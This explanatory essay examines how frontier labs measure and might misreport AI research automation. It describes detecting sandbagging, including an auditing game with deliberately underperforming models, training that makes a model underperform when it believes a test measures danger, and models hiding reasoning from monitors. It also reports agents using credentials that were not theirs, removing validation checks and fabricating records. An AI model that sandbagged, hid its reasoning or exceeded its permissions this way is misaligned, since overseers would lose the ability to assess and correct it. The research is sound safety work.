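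Anthropic produced the index from Slack messages and other internal records, using its own models to make the ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risk. The boundary between AL3 and AL4 is also a matter of degree, because a rater has to judge from a conversation how closely the researcher was directing Claude. If Anthropic told the rater to be a little stricter, some of the 26% would be reclassified as collaboration, and nobody outside the company could show that the new figure was false.

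Anthropic has made at least one reporting choice to its own disadvantage. It reported that about 6% of its AI research compute went to safety work in a sample week in July. According to CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, when compute advanced safety and capability equally, the company counted it as capability work, which makes the safety share look smaller. If a rule required a minimum share for safety, Anthropic would have a reason to count that compute as safety work.

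### Why 26% need not mean twice the speed

In the same month, Anthropic estimated that AI had sped up its progress by a factor of at least 1.5, according to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The estimate appeared in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the technical document published with the model. Anthropic did not conclude that AI had doubled its rate of progress for a sustained period.

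This is compatible with the 26%, because the index measures how much of the work Claude does and the threshold concerns how fast the company's models improve. Suppose that the work Claude leads goes four times as fast as before, and that the 10% on which it does not even collaborate goes no faster. That leaves 64%, on which Claude collaborates and which speeds up by a factor b. If the steps follow one another and the percentages reflect the time each kind of work used to take, the whole process speeds up by

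1 / (0.26/4 + 0.64/b + 0.10).

| Speed-up of the collaborative work (b) | Speed-up of the whole process |
|---|---|
| none | 1.2 times |
| 1.25 times | 1.5 times |
| 1.5 times | 1.7 times |
| 2 times | 2.1 times |

These speed-ups are invented, but they show that the same 26% is consistent with either a small gain or more than a doubling. The result depends mostly on b, which the index doesn't measure.

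The formula is a version of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the slowest remaining step limits the gain from speeding up the others. At Anthropic, human review became the bottleneck as Claude wrote more code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Experiments also need chips, so researchers who write code twice as fast may just wait longer for a free cluster.

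Chan and colleagues point out that measures of automation can mislead in both directions. If AI did nearly all the research but progress still had to wait for people to set its direction, the metrics would be high without much acceleration. If AI then took over that last task, progress could speed up dramatically while the metrics barely moved.

It is also hard to decide how much of an acceleration to attribute to AI. In November METR published its own estimate for Anthropic, based on internal data. The company's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). On a simple reading,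 AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, which gives a speed-up of about 1.7 from AI alone. AI would then not have doubled Anthropic's pace by itself, although the same calculation gives 2.4 at the upper end of the interval.

The comparison period also matters. Anthropic's threshold refers to the pace of 2018 to 2024, while METR used March 2024 to October 2025 as its baseline and warned that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the pace easier to double. Yet thezvi reports that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read METR's report alongside Anthropic's policy and thought Anthropic had already crossed its threshold.

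The reported speed-up depends on which models are counted. Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 gave a speed-up of 1.7 times. METR's figure is higher because it included new models that Anthropic hadn't released, Infobae explains. A developer that calculates its pace from released models uses data that everyone can check, but leaves out the systems a regulator would most want to know about.

Outsiders can't resolve these questions because most of the relevant evidence is inside the company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to read it. Better access would therefore narrow the dispute but might not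 end it.

### What else companies could measure

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics, to be used in combination because each has weaknesses. Nine of them bear on the extent of automation:

| Metric | What can distort it |
|---|---|
| AI performance on research tasks | The set-up of the task and the software around the model |
| AI compared with people and with mixed teams | The choice of tasks and the skill of the people |
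| Staff surveys on productivity | Staff misjudging their own gains |
| AI's part in major decisions | Researchers playing down how much they relied on AI |
| How researchers spend their time | A change in company priorities |
| Number and performance of researchers | Funding and the job market |
| Division of compute among activities | Different companies sorting the same work differently |
| Compute as a share of research spending | Chip prices and the size of training runs |
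| List of actions AI may take without approval | Practice that differs from the written rules |

The other five concern oversight and the pace of progress. They cover tests of whether a company would catch an AI sabotaging its research, tests for misalignment, gains in computing efficiency, defects in AI-generated work, and real incidents in which an AI tried to subvert research.

The compute and spending figures look the most useful for a trigger, since companies already record them for planning and accounting. Chan and colleagues expect internal inference, which includes running AI research agents, to take a growing share of compute as automation advances. But companies regard such figures as highly sensitive. The paper suggests confidential reports to governments, perhaps combined into industry-wide totals. Totals would help a government follow the trend, but a rule that reallocates one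 company's chips requires that company's own figure.

Many of the metrics also record automation only after it has happened. The companies would collect most of the data themselves, and Chan and colleagues warn that companies "could understate the degree of automation for fear of government intervention". They give no example of this, but they recommend that independent organisations corroborate the results.

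For now, companies choose what to publish, and what they stand to gain shapes those choices. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies".

### Customers, investors and recruits

Customers pay for capable models, and investors pay for companies that seem likely to build better ones. Skilled researchers like to work where progress is fastest. Anthropic had another reason to look strong in November, when it was preparing what KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* describes as potentially the biggest initial public offering ever. Chan and colleagues expect organisations to publish strong results on AI research tasks for marketing and recruiting, and to omit weak results or report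 them selectively.

Selective reporting can overstate capability even if every score is real. Arena is a public leaderboard where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. In 2025 researchers criticised it for letting companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. If ten equally good versions have scores that vary by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best score will be about 15 points too high on average. Stanford HAI cites research suggesting that a model's position on Arena may partly reflect adaptation to the platform rather than general capability.

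Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes the claim that Anthropic's Mythos model quadrupled its staff's productivity. The writer's low-confidence best guess is that the model helped about as much as making everyone work 1.55 times as fast, or about 1.75 times for research engineering alone. He also thinks that well-informed Anthropic employees who have thought carefully about the question would put the figure closer to 1.5 than to 4. If he is right, the claim was too high by a factor of more than two.

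Later estimates were even higher. In informal Slack polls and interviews, Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Infobae reports that METR considered this very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers and because one person's gain does not speed up the whole company equally. Staff may have answered honestly but thought only of the tasks where AI helps most.

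A survey of this kind can also support a reassuring conclusion. Anthropic used one in the automated research section of its February 2026 risk report. METR (2026) reviewed that section in May and found that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion. It criticised the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and mentioned its own earlier research showing how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the danger of a large acceleration before research is fully automated, an omission that makes the risk look smaller. Soft evidence can therefore be used to impress investors or to calm a regulator, and readers have to know which audience a figure was meant for.

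Developers sometimes have reason to understate automation even without a reallocation rule. Chan and colleagues note that a system that outperformed teams of people and AI could alarm the public about unemployment or loss of control. Researchers may also worry about their reputations if they admit how much they relied on AI for an important decision. At present, these motives seem weaker than the commercial motive to appear ahead.

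### High classifications and one low report

OpenAI has several times chosen the higher risk classification when it was unsure whether a model had reached the threshold. In July 2025 it treated ChatGPT agent as "High" for biological and chemical risks, although it acknowledged in the system card that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. In February 2026 it gave GPT-5.3-Codex the same classification for cyber risks, again as a precaution. If developers generally understated dangerous capabilities, they would probably classify such doubtful cases as safe, and a developer hoping to avoid restrictions could have said that its tests had not shown the threshold to be crossed.

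GPT-6 Astra is stronger evidence because OpenAI gave up more by classifying it as it did. In August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the unreleased model was "Critical" for cyber risks, and it paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet its strengthened controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). On 1 September it confirmed the classification, the first time it had put a model at that level. It also restricted Astra's full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, as Axios reported that month. OpenAI wrote the policy, tested the model and applied the restrictions itself.

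These decisions also have less flattering explanations. Calling a model too dangerous to release in full advertises how powerful it is. Outsiders can also discover cyber capability relatively easily, and a company that classified a model too low could face serious consequences if someone later used it in an attack. A low estimate of how much AI speeds up a company's own research carries less risk, because few outsiders could show it to be wrong.

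Anthropic's August 2026 risk report directly addresses research automation. METR read the public version, a private version and other unpublished data, and concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", KSL reports. This is the closest the evidence comes to a documented case of a frontier developer understating its progress, but it does not establish that Anthropic meant to mislead, and KSL mentions no finding about intent. The company may have withheld details to protect commercial secrets, which was one of its reasons for redacting METR's November report. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that those redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could help others go faster.

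Anthropic also gave METR the data that revealed the gap and let it publish the criticism, which a company trying to deceive would be unlikely to do. But a regulator that had only the public report would have seen less acceleration than was taking place, whatever the reason for the gap.

### Why the record may not last

When these companies published their figures, none stood to lose research compute under a reallocation rule. In the payoff condition, the gain from a low report (G) was therefore close to zero, while the commercial benefit of a high one (R) was often large. With those incentives, even an unscrupulous developer would report high figures, so the record can't show which developers would stay candid if G rose to billions of dollars.

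Similarly, someone who watched only the 1984–85 NBA season, when the draft did not reward losing, might have concluded that professional teams do not lose on purpose.

OpenAI's handling of Astra is a partial exception, since the company limited its internal work as well as its customers. But it chose those limits itself and could lift them once satisfied with its controls. Under a reallocation rule, a regulator could take away most of a company's research chips and decide when to return them.

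Anthropic expects its published measurements to shift if companies coordinate on pacing. They might shift because the company gives Claude less research to do or because it rates the same work differently, and the index alone would look the same in both cases.

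## Catching deliberate underperformance in tests

The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect sandbagging on AI research tests in two ways. They could fine-tune the model, training it a little further on AI research tasks like those in the test, and see whether its score jumps. They could also have AI systems review all of the company's AI research for training aimed at underperformance. The group cites no experiment for either method. A December 2025 experiment directly relevant to the first method had mixed results.

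### Three explanations for one score

Suppose a model completes 40 of 100 AI research tasks. It may have failed the other 60 through inability, weak elicitation or sandbagging.

Further training helps to distinguish inability from weak elicitation or intentional underperformance. A model that lacks a skill normally needs many examples to learn it. If training on a single worked example raises the result from 40 tasks to 75, the model could probably do most of the extra tasks already. Inability is then unlikely, but the low first result could still be due to weak elicitation or intent, because a good example can bring out unused ability in either case.

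Statistical tests on the scores have the same limit. Suppose that in a milder case 16 tasks go from failure to success after the training and 4 go the other way. If the training had made no difference, a change in either direction would be equally likely, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 1.2% of the time. The improvement is probably real, but the test doesn't show what caused it.

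Multiple-choice questions can give slightly stronger evidence of deliberate underperformance. A model that guesses on 100 questions with four options each should get about 25 right, and would get 12 or fewer right only about once in a thousand attempts. A score of 12 therefore suggests that the model knew many of the answers and avoided them. Psychologists use the same reasoning to detect people who feign memory loss. This method works only against crude sandbagging, because a model that imitates a weaker one stays above the guessing rate.

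### Two teams and five models

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, set up a contest to test how well current methods detect sandbagging. The researchers came from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic. A red team of three or four people prepared five models, two of which sandbagged. A blue team of the same size had to identify which models sandbagged without knowing how the red team had made any of them.

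The models took up to five tests, covering general reasoning, coding, difficult science questions, computer-security puzzles and tic-tac-toe. The red team had to prove that each sandbagger could score at least 10 percentage points higher on at least one of them. The referees therefore knew which models were sandbagging, which a regulator never would. The red team could also give any model odd habits that didn't affect its ability, so that strange behaviour alone would not identify a sandbagger.

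Cedar, the first sandbagger, underperformed on many tests. Oak, the second, underperformed only on the security puzzles. The other three models were honest:

- Baobab used too many double negatives and repeated the options in multiple-choice questions, as Oak also did.
- Maple sometimes switched between Greek, Chinese and Arabic while reasoning.
- Yew was a small model that the red team had padded to look larger.

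The blue team had 160 person-hours in which it could change the prompts, inspect the models' internal activity and compare each model with a small one that it knew to be honest. It then had another 80 hours in which it could also train the models. Before the main contest, both teams played a trial game with five simpler models, in which the red team made only a token effort.

| Stage | Sandbaggers caught | Honest models wrongly flagged |
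|---|---|---|
| Trial game | 1 of 2 | 0 of 3 |
| Main game, without training | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
| Main game, with training | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 |

To win, the blue team had to assign a probability of sandbagging of at least 90% to each sandbagger and at most 50% to each honest model. Without training, it assigned more than 90% to all three honest models and only 25% to Cedar, a sandbagger, which it reported was the one model it would be confident about deploying. With training, it raised Cedar to 96% and correctly cleared Maple, an honest model, but it lowered Oak from 93% to 49% and so missed a sandbagger it had caught before. It judged one of the five models correctly without training and two with training, while coin tosses would have averaged two and a half.

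The stated probabilities are probably exaggerated, because the rules rewarded confident verdicts. Taylor and colleagues also warn that ten models and one blue team are too few to estimate a detection rate. The table's "one of two" therefore doesn't justify using 50% as the detection probability in the payoff condition. The results for individual methods are more useful. The researchers tried some of these methods only after the game, when they knew which models were sandbagging.

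| Method | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript analysis | People and AI systems read the model's answers for suspicious mistakes | Found nothing on Cedar and raised false alarms about honest models |
| Prompting | Testers vary the instructions and look for a jump in the score | Raised some honest models' scores more than Cedar's |
| User personas | The model writes the user's side of a conversation, in case it incriminates itself | Sandbaggers did so no more often than honest models |
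| Deception probes | A simple classifier looks for signs of deception in the model's internal activity | Correctly indicated Cedar, with false alarms elsewhere |
| Sandbagging probes | The same, but trained to recognise sandbagging itself | About as useful as deception probes |
| Noise injection | Testers disturb the model's internal activity at random | Possibly useful with great effort, with false alarms |
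| Sparse autoencoders | A tool separates internal activity into features that people can interpret | Some suspicious features, but no clear way to avoid false alarms |
| Training on the tested task | The model learns from a correct demonstration | Restored the full performance of both sandbaggers and raised some honest scores |
| Training on another task | The same, with a demonstration from a different test | Useful against Cedar, but not against narrow sandbagging like Oak's |
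| Training against refusals | The model learns not to decline requests | No improvement in either sandbagger |

### Why honest models looked guilty

The methods that used only a model's answers did worst. Cedar's mistakes closely resembled those of a genuinely weaker model, and the blue team found nothing suspicious in them.

The team did find a lot to suspect in the honest models. Yew was a small model that looked large, so the team expected more of it and distrusted its clumsy mistakes. An automated reviewer flagged Baobab's 49.9% score on the science questions as a sign that the model was deliberately aiming for 50%. A regulator could easily make the same mistake. METR judged GPT-5.6 Sol partly by the long-term trend in AI capabilities, and anyone who relies too heavily on that trend will suspect every model that falls short of it.

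Prompting misled the team even more. The team tried sixteen sets of instructions, including Bible verses that should have made no difference, and several irrelevant prompts raised the scores of honest models. Different honest models responded to different prompts, so the comparison with the trusted small model did not help. Prompting succeeded only once, when Oak improved by 8 points on the security puzzles and the team correctly found this suspicious.

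The deception probes were probably the best method of the first phase, and they gave Cedar high scores across many tests. But they also responded to double negatives, which produced false alarms on Baobab. The team could not establish that the probes were detecting deception rather than something correlated with it, so it gave them little weight. A regulator would face the same problem, since a company threatened with a penalty of several billion dollars would ask what the probe had measured.

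Noise injection had seemed promising in earlier work because random disturbance sometimes made a sandbagging model perform better. Taylor and colleagues tried it after the game and got more ambiguous results than they had hoped, possibly because the noise also brings out ability that ordinary weak elicitation has missed.

### What a single demonstration can do

Training on the tested task worked much better. For each test, the blue team took one transcript in which a stronger model, Claude Opus 4, solved a problem correctly. The team trained the suspect model on this transcript repeatedly and kept the version with the highest score. Cedar's scores rose sharply, especially on the tests where it had been underperforming most.

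The blue team ran out of time before it could also train Oak on the security puzzles, the only test on which Oak sandbagged. When the researchers tried this afterwards, Oak's score rose by about 35 points. Training on the right tasks would probably also have shown that Yew was not sandbagging. With more time, the blue team might have judged four models correctly, although that estimate relies on hindsight.

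Baobab would still have been a problem, because the training raised its science score by 10 points although it had hidden nothing. The trusted small model also gained 10 points on some reasoning tasks. Oak had been hiding about 13 points on the security puzzles, but its score improved by 35, which overstated the concealment by more than 20.

A jump after training is therefore fairly weak evidence of intent. The regulator needs evidence of intent to impose the penalty F, but to apply the reallocation trigger it only needs to know what the model can do. If the official score always comes from a test that restores the hidden ability, the developer never obtains G, so it has nothing to gain from sandbagging even if nobody can prove that it tried.

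Taylor and colleagues recommend much the same approach. In the short term, developers should train models on the tested task to remove any sandbagging, whether or not they can detect it. In the longer term, researchers need to establish that such training keeps working and find reliable ways to detect sandbagging.

### From exam questions to AI research

The first method proposed by the AI Futures Project is close to the one that worked, but AI research is harder to test than anything in the game. The game's tests have clearly correct answers, whereas a research task may take several days and have many acceptable outcomes, so a low score may reflect a disagreement about quality.

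Someone also has to supply the correct demonstrations. In the game they came from a stronger model, but a regulator testing the most capable model in existence would need human experts to write them. The game limited the blue team to sixteen demonstrations per test to simulate that cost. A full record of an expert designing, running and interpreting an experiment would cost far more than a worked physics problem.

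A regulator also could not save money by using demonstrations from an easier field. Training on other tasks did not help against narrow sandbagging, so a worked coding problem might not reveal that a model was holding back on the design of experiments. The demonstration also must not give away the answer. After a single demonstration, most models in the game played tic-tac-toe almost perfectly, because the opponent always made the same moves and a model could win by repeating what it had seen. A research task with one fixed solution would have the same weakness.

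The training also may not work as well on other sandbagging models. The red team built the underperformance into Cedar and Oak directly, which may make it easier to remove than sandbagging that arises from a model's own aims or from its reasoning during a test. Both models also came from the same original model. The experiment is good evidence that one demonstration can be enough, but it doesn't show that one is usually enough.

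### Models that recognise a test

A model can underperform selectively only if something distinguishes the test from ordinary work. Many models can now tell the difference, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. OpenAI has found that this ability increases with each generation of models, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). More capable models are better at noticing artificial data, inconsistent responses from simulated tools, and obstacles that seem designed to provoke a particular reaction, so newer models may recognize tests that earlier ones did not.

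Evaluation awareness can make a test result misleadingly high or low. Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared six models' behavior in a test of whether they respect warnings with their behavior in similar situations during real use of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. In their written reasoning, the models mentioned being evaluated in 57% to 84% of test runs and 5% to 24% of real cases.

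The likely explanation is that many of the models misunderstood the purpose of the test. Models succeeded 61% of the time when they correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 23% of the time when they concluded that it was about resisting malicious instructions, which called for the opposite response. Infobae reports that the researchers matched tests with real cases only approximately and that six models are a small sample. The study also measured safe behaviour rather than ability, but a model could similarly score low on a capability test because it misjudged what the test required, and testers might mistake this for sandbagging.

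A model can recognise a test without trying to deceive the testers. In *Propensities Please*, Haroen, Lorkowski and colleagues (2026) placed 13 openly available reasoning models in simple tests that were easy to recognise as tests. Each model had an opportunity to misbehave and, if it wanted to hide this tendency, a reason to behave well while observed. None reliably hid the tendency this way. Mostly they either refused out of honesty or misbehaved even though they knew they were being tested.

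### When a model believes the test measures danger

A reallocation rule could give a model its own motive to underperform, if the model has aims that a high score would put at risk. Haroen and colleagues simulated this situation by instructing the model Kimi K2.6 to act as though it had a hidden goal, then giving it ordinary data-analysis questions. In one version of the test, a note with each question described the task as a proxy for dangerous capabilities, where a high score would suggest that the model could sabotage research.

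The model underperformed on 43% of the questions with the note and on none without it. It doubted the note in about half of the cases, and then it nearly always answered properly. The researchers therefore trained it on invented documents that treated the note's claim as an established fact. After this training, it almost never doubted the note and underperformed on 96% of the questions. It still did not underperform when the note was absent.

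The training matters to testers because a model may disbelieve what a prompt tells it about the test and ignore it. A tester who added the danger note without the training and saw no change in scores might conclude that the model does not sandbag, when it had only disbelieved the note. Once the model believes the note, the tester can compare its scores on the same questions with and without it. This comparison doesn't require access to the model's written reasoning or internal activity, or a correct demonstration of the task.

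The evidence comes from one model playing a part, so it shows only that the method can reveal a tendency the researchers had put there. The training might also create a tendency to misbehave in a model that had none. Haroen and colleagues checked for this by applying a similar procedure to an unmodified model in a test of honesty, and found no such effect. They also warn that finding no difference between the two versions does not prove that a model lacks the tendency, because it may still not believe the documents or may lack a strong enough reason to act on them.

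The method can also fail when the developer is the suspect. It can detect a model whose performance depends on whether the test appears to measure danger. But if the developer had trained the model to do badly at AI research in every test, it would get the same low score with or without the note. The demonstration method looks more promising for that case, and a regulator would probably want both.

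### Whether AI auditors could find the training

The AI Futures Project's second proposed method is to look for the cause of the sandbagging in the company's own research. AI reviewers could read far more of it than people could, and similar reviewers can already find serious misconduct in large volumes of material. OpenAI gives AI auditors large amounts of computing power to search for failures, and Infobae reports that they have found models using credentials that were not theirs, removing validation checks that blocked them and fabricating records.

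Fabricated records are obviously wrong once found, but training aimed at underperformance may look much like ordinary safety work. Companies sometimes try to make a model forget how to do something dangerous, and Taylor and colleagues point out that a shallow attempt can leave the ability in place but hidden. The company would then have a sandbagging model and an honest explanation for it. A reviewer who found the training would still have to determine its purpose.

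Deliberate underperformance is also harder to catch because there are so many legitimate training runs. Suppose a company does 10,000 runs in a year, large and small, and one of them is aimed at underperformance. If the AI reviewer has a 90% chance of flagging that run and wrongly flags 1% of the others, it will raise about 100 false alarms, and the chance that any particular flagged run is the one aimed at underperformance will be less than 1%. A few human investigators could still check a hundred cases. But these error rates are invented, and a reviewer as suspicious as the one that objected to Baobab's 49.9% would flag far more runs.

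Some kinds of underperformance also involve no such training. A developer may test its model only lightly or instruct it to hold back during the test, or the model may hold back without being told. The review therefore covers only one cause of a low score, but that cause is the most deliberate, and the fear of leaving a permanent record might deter a company from trying it.

In the remaining cases, auditors would have to observe the model itself. Most current models write out some of their reasoning before they act, and a model that decides to fail a question may write down that decision. The game could not test this, because Cedar and Oak did not need to reason about whether to underperform. Sandbaggers that do reason about it might be easier to catch.

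This source of evidence is becoming less reliable. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) defines monitorability as how well monitors can catch a particular system misbehaving. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties monitorability depends on are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. The findings come from AISI's pre-release tests of frontier models.

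One of these properties is how much a model must write to solve a problem. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), GPT-6 Astra could, without writing out any working, solve maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. Earlier models could do this only for problems that would take about six minutes. Deciding to give a wrong answer probably takes much less thought than a 40-minute maths problem, so a model like Astra might be able to do it without leaving any trace in its text.

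Recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when instructed to, although this is still difficult over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models do this in normal use. In one test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that the evaluators were reading its reasoning. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less once they knew they were being monitored.

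The developers' own reports are consistent with these findings. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) had already described Astra as more capable than earlier models but better at avoiding monitoring. According to 凤凰网, Google DeepMind accepts that Argon is less monitorable than earlier versions, and OpenAI reports a marked decline for Astra. OpenAI's agents also tried to alter records of their own activity, but their reasoning remained readable in those cases, and METR found no evidence that a model had successfully tampered with it. AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly where misbehaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning.

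Sandbagging on a short question is hard to detect because a deliberate wrong answer is easy to hide among honest mistakes. A monitor has a better chance of catching it on a research task lasting several days, because the model would have to keep up the pretence over a long record. Monitoring may therefore work best on the long tasks for which demonstrations are most expensive.

### Tuning every model before the test

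Testers could also make tuning a routine part of every test. This is usually done to correct inflated scores. Developers that want to look good train their models on questions similar to those in well-known tests. If the tester gives every model the same small amount of tuning on the task before scoring it, the unprepared models catch up and the earlier training gives much less advantage.

Let h(t) be the number of points that a model gains from an amount t of such tuning, and suppose that the gains level off at a maximum of H. A developer that has already done an amount e before the tester adds t gains

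h(e + t) − h(t), which is at most H − h(t).

If H is 15 points and the tester's tuning provides 13 of them, even unlimited preparation can add only 2 more. Enough tuning removes the advantage of preparing. The tester does not need to know who has prepared or how much.

The same tuning also removes the reward for a low score, but only when the developer has neglected to prepare its model or test it properly, since the tester now does that work. This is useful because weak testing is the hardest kind of understating to punish.

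The argument doesn't apply to deliberate sandbagging. A developer who inflates a score pushes it in the same direction as the tester, and the same ceiling limits both, but nothing in the formula limits how far a developer can push the score down. Suppose a model would honestly score 70 after tuning, sandbagging lowers this by 30 points, and a fraction k of the reduction survives the tuning. The score is then 70 − 30k. If the trigger is 60, the developer stays below it when more than a third of the reduction survives.

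Whether tuning removes the reward for a low score therefore depends on k, which only experiments can determine. A single demonstration reduced k to zero for both Cedar and Oak. But a developer with billions of dollars at stake would have a reason to look for underperformance that survives tuning, which no model in the game had. Tuning each model until its score stops rising would cost more than giving every model the same small amount of tuning, but it would be safer.

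Tuning every model also makes false alarms less harmful. In the game, Baobab's 10-point improvement counted as evidence against an honest model. If all models are tuned and the regulator sets the trigger based on tuned scores, nobody has to explain why a score rose. Some unfairness would remain, because tuning helps some honest models more than others and could push one of them over the trigger sooner. The tester would also need permission to train the company's model.

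Even perfect tuning can only bring out the ability of the model the company submits. If that model is an older or smaller one, as Yew was underneath its padding, the tester will find that its low score reflects its real ability.

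## How soon outsiders learn of internal progress

If a company submits an older model for testing, outsiders will usually find out eventually, because the company wants to sell the newer one. The detection probability in the payoff condition is therefore close to one. But the company keeps whatever it gained before outsiders found out. The hypothetical developer with 100,000 chips can use 40,000 more for research as long as its reported score stays below the trigger. It gets 240,000 extra chip-months of research if outsiders take six months to learn the truth, compared with 40,000 if they take one month.

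The observation lag is the time between a company developing a capability and outsiders learning of it. It matters to rivals as well as regulators, because a company that has agreed to slow down will want to know quickly if another has not slowed down.

### Two firms and a delayed view

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government making them. Each firm can work at any speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed), and its capability is the total work it has done. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1. Whenever the more capable firm's capability is ahead of safety knowledge, there is a risk of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. The firms are pacing if both keep to speed g, which avoids this risk, and racing if both go at full speed.

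A firm with capability A₁ whose rival has capability A₂ earns profit in proportion to e^(αA₁ − βA₂). Here α measures how much a firm gains from its own progress, and β measures how much it loses from its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more if they advance together.

In the version with a lag, a firm deploys its progress a time L after making it, and the progress earns money and becomes visible only then. Suppose L is six months and one firm secretly starts racing in January. It releases its first product that is better than agreed in July. The rival sees this and starts racing too, but its faster work does not reach the market until the following January. By then the first firm has had six months of extra profit and is still ahead.

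Whether that temptation is strong enough to break the agreement depends on the risk of disaster. Let λ be the effective hazard, which is the constant rate of risk that would make racing as attractive as it is under the actual, possibly rising, risk. Let λmax be the highest rate the risk can reach. Fudenberg and Koh's Proposition 4 then has three parts:

| Condition | Can joint pacing last? |
|---|---|
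| λ < (1 − g)(α − β) | No, however short the lag |
| λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β) and λmax < (1 − g)α | Only if the lag is no longer than a cut-off L* |
| λ ≥ (1 − g)α | Yes, however long the lag |

The lower limit, (1 − g)(α − β), is the extra profit growth that the firms get if they race together instead of pacing together. If the risk is smaller than that, both would rather race, and no amount of openness will change this. The upper limit, (1 − g)α, is the extra growth that one firm gets by racing when its rival's behaviour stays the same. If the risk is larger than that, a firm would keep to the slow pace even if nobody could catch it racing. Between the limits, each firm prefers joint pacing to joint racing but may do better still by cheating.

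It is also an equilibrium for both firms to race, whatever the lag. A short lag makes pacing possible, but two firms that expect each other to race will still race.

### How long a lag the agreement can survive

The cut-off L* is the lag at which secret racing is worth exactly as much as pacing. If the risk is constant whenever a firm is ahead of safety, both values have simple formulas. Let r be the rate at which firms discount future profits, and measure everything in years of current profit. Pacing is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)). Secret racing is worth

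(1 − e^(−aL))/a + e^(−aL)/b,

where a = r + λ − α + βg and b = r + λ − α + β. The first term is the profit from the period when the rival's products still reflect the slow pace, and the second is the profit from the open race that follows.

Take some invented numbers. Safety advances at half of full speed, so g is 0.5. A year of full-speed work multiplies a firm's own profit by 2.7 (α = 1) and cuts its rival's by 55% (β = 0.8), and r is 0.4. Pacing is then worth 3.33 years of current profit, and secret racing is worth the following:

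| Yearly risk of disaster when racing | Secret racing, one-month lag | Secret racing, six-month lag | Longest lag at which pacing lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.44 | 4.02 | none |
| 15% | 2.95 | 3.44 | 5 months |
| 20% | 2.58 | 3.00 | 10 months |
| 30% | 2.07 | 2.39 | 22 months |

At a risk of 15%, the firm gains slightly by cheating if outsiders learn of its progress six months late, but clearly loses if they learn one month late. At 30%, it loses in both cases. Firms that take the danger seriously can therefore tolerate fairly poor information about each other's progress, but firms that think the danger is slight need that information almost immediately.

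### The lead that a secret start builds

During the lag, the firm that breaks away works at speed 1 for a time L and completes an amount of work L. Its rival is still working at speed g and completes gL. When the rival finds out, it is behind by

L − gL = L(1 − g).

If the agreed pace is half of full speed, a six-month lag produces a lead worth three months of full-speed work, and a one-month lag produces a lead of half a month. The lead grows as the agreed pace slows, so a strict slowdown needs faster disclosure than a mild one. With a six-month lag, the lead is 4.8 months if firms have agreed to go at a fifth of full speed, but only 1.2 months at four fifths.

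The rival can stop the lead from growing by racing, but it cannot close the gap, because both firms are now working at full speed. With the invented numbers above, a three-month lead makes the cheating firm's profits 22% higher than if the two were level, for as long as the race lasts. A half-month lead adds only about 3%. The threat of renewed racing therefore deters cheating less as the lag grows. The open race hurts the cheating firm by bringing back the risk of disaster and a faster rival, but a large enough lead makes up for that.

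The threat must also be believable, because a firm that carries it out exposes itself to the same disaster. It is believable in the middle range of the proposition. Once the race has begun, a firm that gave up a unit of capability would lose more profit than the reduction in risk is worth to it, so racing is its best choice whatever it believes about its rival's hidden progress.

A firm can shorten L without releasing anything by letting others see its undeployed models, for instance through an embedded evaluator, as Fudenberg and Koh suggest. They point out that firms can benefit from committing to this in advance. If a firm's rival will know within a month that the firm has sped up, the rival can risk staying slow, and both are better off.

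In the model, however, outsiders automatically learn a company's true capability when the lag ends. In practice, companies would have to report on undeployed models themselves or give someone else the means to measure them. If a company files a report every month but understates its capability each time, the lag still lasts until release. Such reports may even do more harm than not reporting, because they give the rival a reason to feel safe.

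### When a firm cannot start again

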